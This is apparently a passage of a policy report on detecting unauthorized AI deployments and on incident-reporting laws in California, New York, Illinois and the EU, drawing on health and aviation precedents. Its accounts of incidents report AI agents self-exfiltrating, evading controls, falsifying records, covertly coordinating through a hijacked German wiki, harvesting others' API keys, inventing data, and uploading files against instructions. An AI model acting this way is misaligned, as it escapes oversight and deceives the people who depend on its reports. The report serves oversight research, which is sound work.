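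Accounting can also miss activity that was never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, which their checks of its declared material had not exposed. The IAEA responded by adding searches to its accounting. It sought wider access and looked for traces of undeclared work, for example by testing dust and soil.

An AI authority would probably need both searches and an inventory of processors, because each can miss deployments that the other could catch. An agent that uses a stolen account runs on processors whose location is known, so only a search could find it. A search of known providers would miss a self-exfiltrated model on undeclared processors, but an inventory might show that those processors were missing.

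## Duties to report and access to data

Searching, sampling and taking an inventory all depend on records held by private companies. Developers have their agents' logs, compute providers have billing records, and website owners have visitor logs. An authority would need the legal power to demand these records in order to combine them. Health departments have had a similar power since the nineteenth century, and several new AI laws include parts of it.

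### How notifiable-disease law works

A notifiable-disease law specifies which diseases must be reported, who must report them, how soon, and to which office. In England, a doctor who suspects that a patient has a listed disease must tell the local authority within three days, or within 24 hours if the case is urgent, without waiting for a test result. A laboratory that identifies a listed germ reports it separately to the national health agency, so a case can still be detected if the doctor forgets to report it. The government can also add to the list quickly, as it did with COVID-19 in March 2020.

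Doctors must report measles even when the case is mild, because the aim is to find the source and stop the spread. A similar AI law would require developers, API hosts and compute providers to report self-exfiltration, stolen weights and other kinds of unauthorized deployment, even if nobody had been hurt.

### What AI laws make reportable

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

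- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes to or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior

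A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use similar categories but allow only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the 72 hours in Illinois start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. This is a little closer to the English rule that doctors report suspected cases.

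The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code's deadline for the most severe disruptions is two days. The code also expressly counts self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the California law does not.

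| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and national authorities |
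| Stolen or self-exfiltrated weights, nobody hurt | Not in itself | Apparently not | Apparently not | Yes, under the code |
| Unauthorized agent activity, no serious harm | Only in some cases of deception | Only in some cases of deception | Only in some cases of deception | Unclear |
| Duty on compute providers and affected websites | None | None | None | None |

The entries for weights in New York and Illinois are tentative. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mentions only "certain" unauthorized access to weights, which probably means access that leads to injury, as in California.

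The injury requirement is a serious gap, comparable to a health department hearing about tuberculosis only when a patient dies. If a thief copies a model's weights and runs the model on a rented server for six months, California's law doesn't require the developer to report the theft after discovering it, as long as nobody has been hurt. A self-exfiltrated model would be reportable only if it had deceived its developer while escaping and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

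New York's legislature considered a broader rule. The bill that the New York State Senate published in 2025 listed, as reportable incidents, the theft or escape of model weights and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" that no user had requested. An incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured first. The final law dropped this approach to match California's more closely. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can make rules, so it might be able to restore part of the broader duty.

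The deception category is the hardest to apply. Agents in the Hugging Face attack got around OpenAI's controls and falsified some of their records, during a test of hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue that this was reportable. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, thinks that US transparency laws would not cover these events. This seems clearly right for the German wiki, where the agents did little damage, but less certain for Hugging Face.

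### Companies and websites without a duty

The four sets of rules apply to companies as developers. A cloud company that rents processors to a thief has no duty to report the thief's model, and a website that finds agents in its logs has no duty to report them. European cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, but those are mostly incidents that disrupt their own services, which a stolen model doesn't do if its operator pays the bill.

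People outside the AI companies can volunteer reports through California's reporting channel, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar one in New York. The form asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The German wiki's administrator could not have answered the last two questions, having no way to know whose agents were editing the site. California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Detecting hidden deployments calls for the opposite priority, because outsiders found most of the 2026 cases.

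A reporting duty for hosts has a precedent in American law, which requires online services to report to a central nonprofit any child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but doesn't require them to search for it. The number of reports from each company therefore depends heavily on how hard the company looks. A similar duty for compute providers would produce useful cases, but the number of reports would be a poor measure of how many unauthorized AI deployments exist unless the law also required a minimum amount of checking.

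### The dispute over the German wiki

The German wiki case shows why an authority can't rely on developers to volunteer information. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

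OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company later said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a model's developers or users intend.

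The Next Web accepts OpenAI's distinction between the two incidents. The Hugging Face attack harmed another company and followed the usual routine for a security breach, whereas the wiki looked to OpenAI more like a research finding. OpenAI had signed the European code, which sets a reporting standard, but agents filling up a dormant wiki don't clearly fit any of the code's categories.

This is a reasonable defense against the charge that OpenAI broke a rule, but a less convincing reason for staying silent when asked directly. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would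 not say when the report arrived. The Commission may therefore have known about the case before the public did.

Nobody outside OpenAI can know what its executives were thinking, but the financial incentive can be calculated. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a developer $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and being caught hiding it costs $40 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 25%. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would lower that threshold only to about 24%, and only for incidents the law covers.

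A duty that begins at discovery can even give a developer a reason not to look for incidents, because the 15 days never start if nobody reads the logs. The independent audits that Illinois will require could help, since an auditor who sampled logs at random might find incidents that the developer had overlooked. But the audits mainly have to assess compliance and internal controls, so an auditor might never open the logs.

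### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework on 16 September, together with reports of six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. More complex cases take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

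The framework covers far more than the law does. In one of the six incidents, a model searched public code for other people's API keys and then invented earnings data it could not find. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. Neither incident seems reportable in California. The public learned of the oldest incident, from October 2025, about 11 months later.

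The weakest part is the slow track, which will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. Another case like the German wiki could easily end up on that track, with no firm publication date. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as a case and which track it takes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the wiki's exposure, already had a section on reporting critical incidents externally, so a written procedure was not enough. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company hopes its new framework will inform shared standards and regulations.

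Reports can also get lost inside a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the team that saw an agent using a message board in May did not pass this on to the leaders who handled the July security alert. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A 72-hour deadline for external reports would help little if the person who noticed the problem never told the person responsible for reporting it.

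### Who would investigate

A report usually gives only the outline of a case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that developers log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or worked together, and which parts of their training had encouraged the behavior. They would also check whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause.

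Investigators would need enough access to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the most thorough investigations, the developer would retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower one first. During an outbreak, health departments similarly warn the public about a contaminated food before they know how it became contaminated.

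METR's review of the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer can limit investigators who have no legal powers. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. It covered roughly one week, excluded a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and gave the investigators a few days in the company's offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on developers' goodwill for future access and have to weigh how critical they can be.

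In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can demand records and testimony, and it is independent of the agency that regulates airlines. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the board to say plainly what went wrong. An AI investigator would need similar powers to do what METR proposes at a company that didn't want to cooperate.

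Bollinger and colleagues instead propose an international monitoring body. It would be federated, with no single country in charge, and would start with public information, such as chatbot transcripts and internet records. National AI safety institutes would help it get access to companies' private data. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropists could fund it now, and they consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable single step. Such funding would also reduce the dependence that Krueger describes. But the body could not compel anyone to share data, so it would get private logs and bills only where a company agreed or a national authority intervened.

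The World Health Organization has a partial solution to the same weakness. It can't enter a country without permission, but under international rules it can ask a government to verify a press report of an outbreak, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. A monitoring body could have sought verification of the first evidence from the German wiki in the same way, if governments had agreed in advance to question developers on its behalf.

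Whoever collects reports also has to check and merge them. The OECD's incident monitor had at least three entries for the German wiki incident within days. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated summary, dates the start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the start in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Using the 2023 date would give a delay of more than three years before the public knew, instead of 103 days. Separate reports to three American states and the EU could create similar duplicates unless every incident had a shared reference number.

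### Privacy and the burden on small companies

Requiring compute providers to report every alarm would give a government the details of many innocent customers. The detector described earlier raised about 1,009 alarms for 9 real cases, so about 1,000 of the customers reported would be lawful. It would be better to require named reports only for probable cases, after the provider has asked the customer for an explanation. Providers could report suspected cases as weekly totals.

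Health authorities protect patients by publishing totals and often withholding very small numbers that might identify someone. California's AI law goes further by exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027. An annual summary is of little use to the owner of a website that agents are using now. Anonymizing it may also fail to hide which companies reported incidents, because so few train models large enough for the law to apply.

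Totals also can't show whether two companies have reported the same deployment, so an authority would need individual records, with the names replaced by codes, to use capture-recapture. US law generally stops cloud companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, except in emergencies and a few other cases. A duty to report individual cases would probably need its own exception in federal law, like the one that lets doctors report diseases without a patient's consent.

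Small compute providers can fairly object to the cost of checking alarms. If each alarm took two hours to check, 1,009 alarms would occupy one employee for about a year. That is a tenth of the staff at a provider with ten employees, but a negligible share at a large cloud company. California exempts small providers and therefore learns nothing from them. An authority could instead pay a random sample of them to take part, which a sentinel network would need anyway, and ask the rest to report only the cases they happen to confirm.

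### Open-weight research and fear of punishment

Developers of open-weight models can't see how other people use them, but Bengio and colleagues point out that openness helps research on capabilities and security. If a law required developers to report every misuse, some might stop releasing weights. A law that required researchers to register each copy could drive away students and small laboratories while doing little to stop thieves, who wouldn't register.

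Both problems shrink if the duty to report depends on an event instead of on possessing a model. A researcher who runs a downloaded model on a university computer would have nothing to report. If the model broke into someone else's system, the researcher would have to report the break-in once they knew about it. This would still discourage some research on dangerous behavior, because an experiment could go wrong and bring in the authorities. The size of this effect is hard to predict, and experience with HIV suggests that such fears can be exaggerated. When American states began to require doctors to report HIV patients by name, many expected people to avoid testing. In a 1998 study, Allyn Nakashima and colleagues compared testing in six states before and after the change and found no significant overall decline at public clinics.

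Fear of punishment is a stronger deterrent to reporting, and aviation has dealt with it the longest. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system collects mostly near misses, which for AI would include blocked attempts to exfiltrate model weights. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels for near misses.

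The protection would need to be narrower for AI companies than for pilots. A pilot who makes a mistake might lose a career, but a large developer can afford a fine and might use prompt reporting to escape responsibility for damage to others. An authority could waive penalties for late discovery or weak monitoring when a developer reports promptly, but still let victims sue. Employees need stronger protection than the company, since they may be reporting something their employer wants to keep quiet.

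Protecting people who report incidents can greatly increase the number of reports without a matching rise in incidents. After Denmark made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and free from punishment in 2001, the number rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company. An AI authority that introduced similar protection should also expect a jump in reports, and would have to measure the new reporting rate before it could compare the new figures with the old ones.
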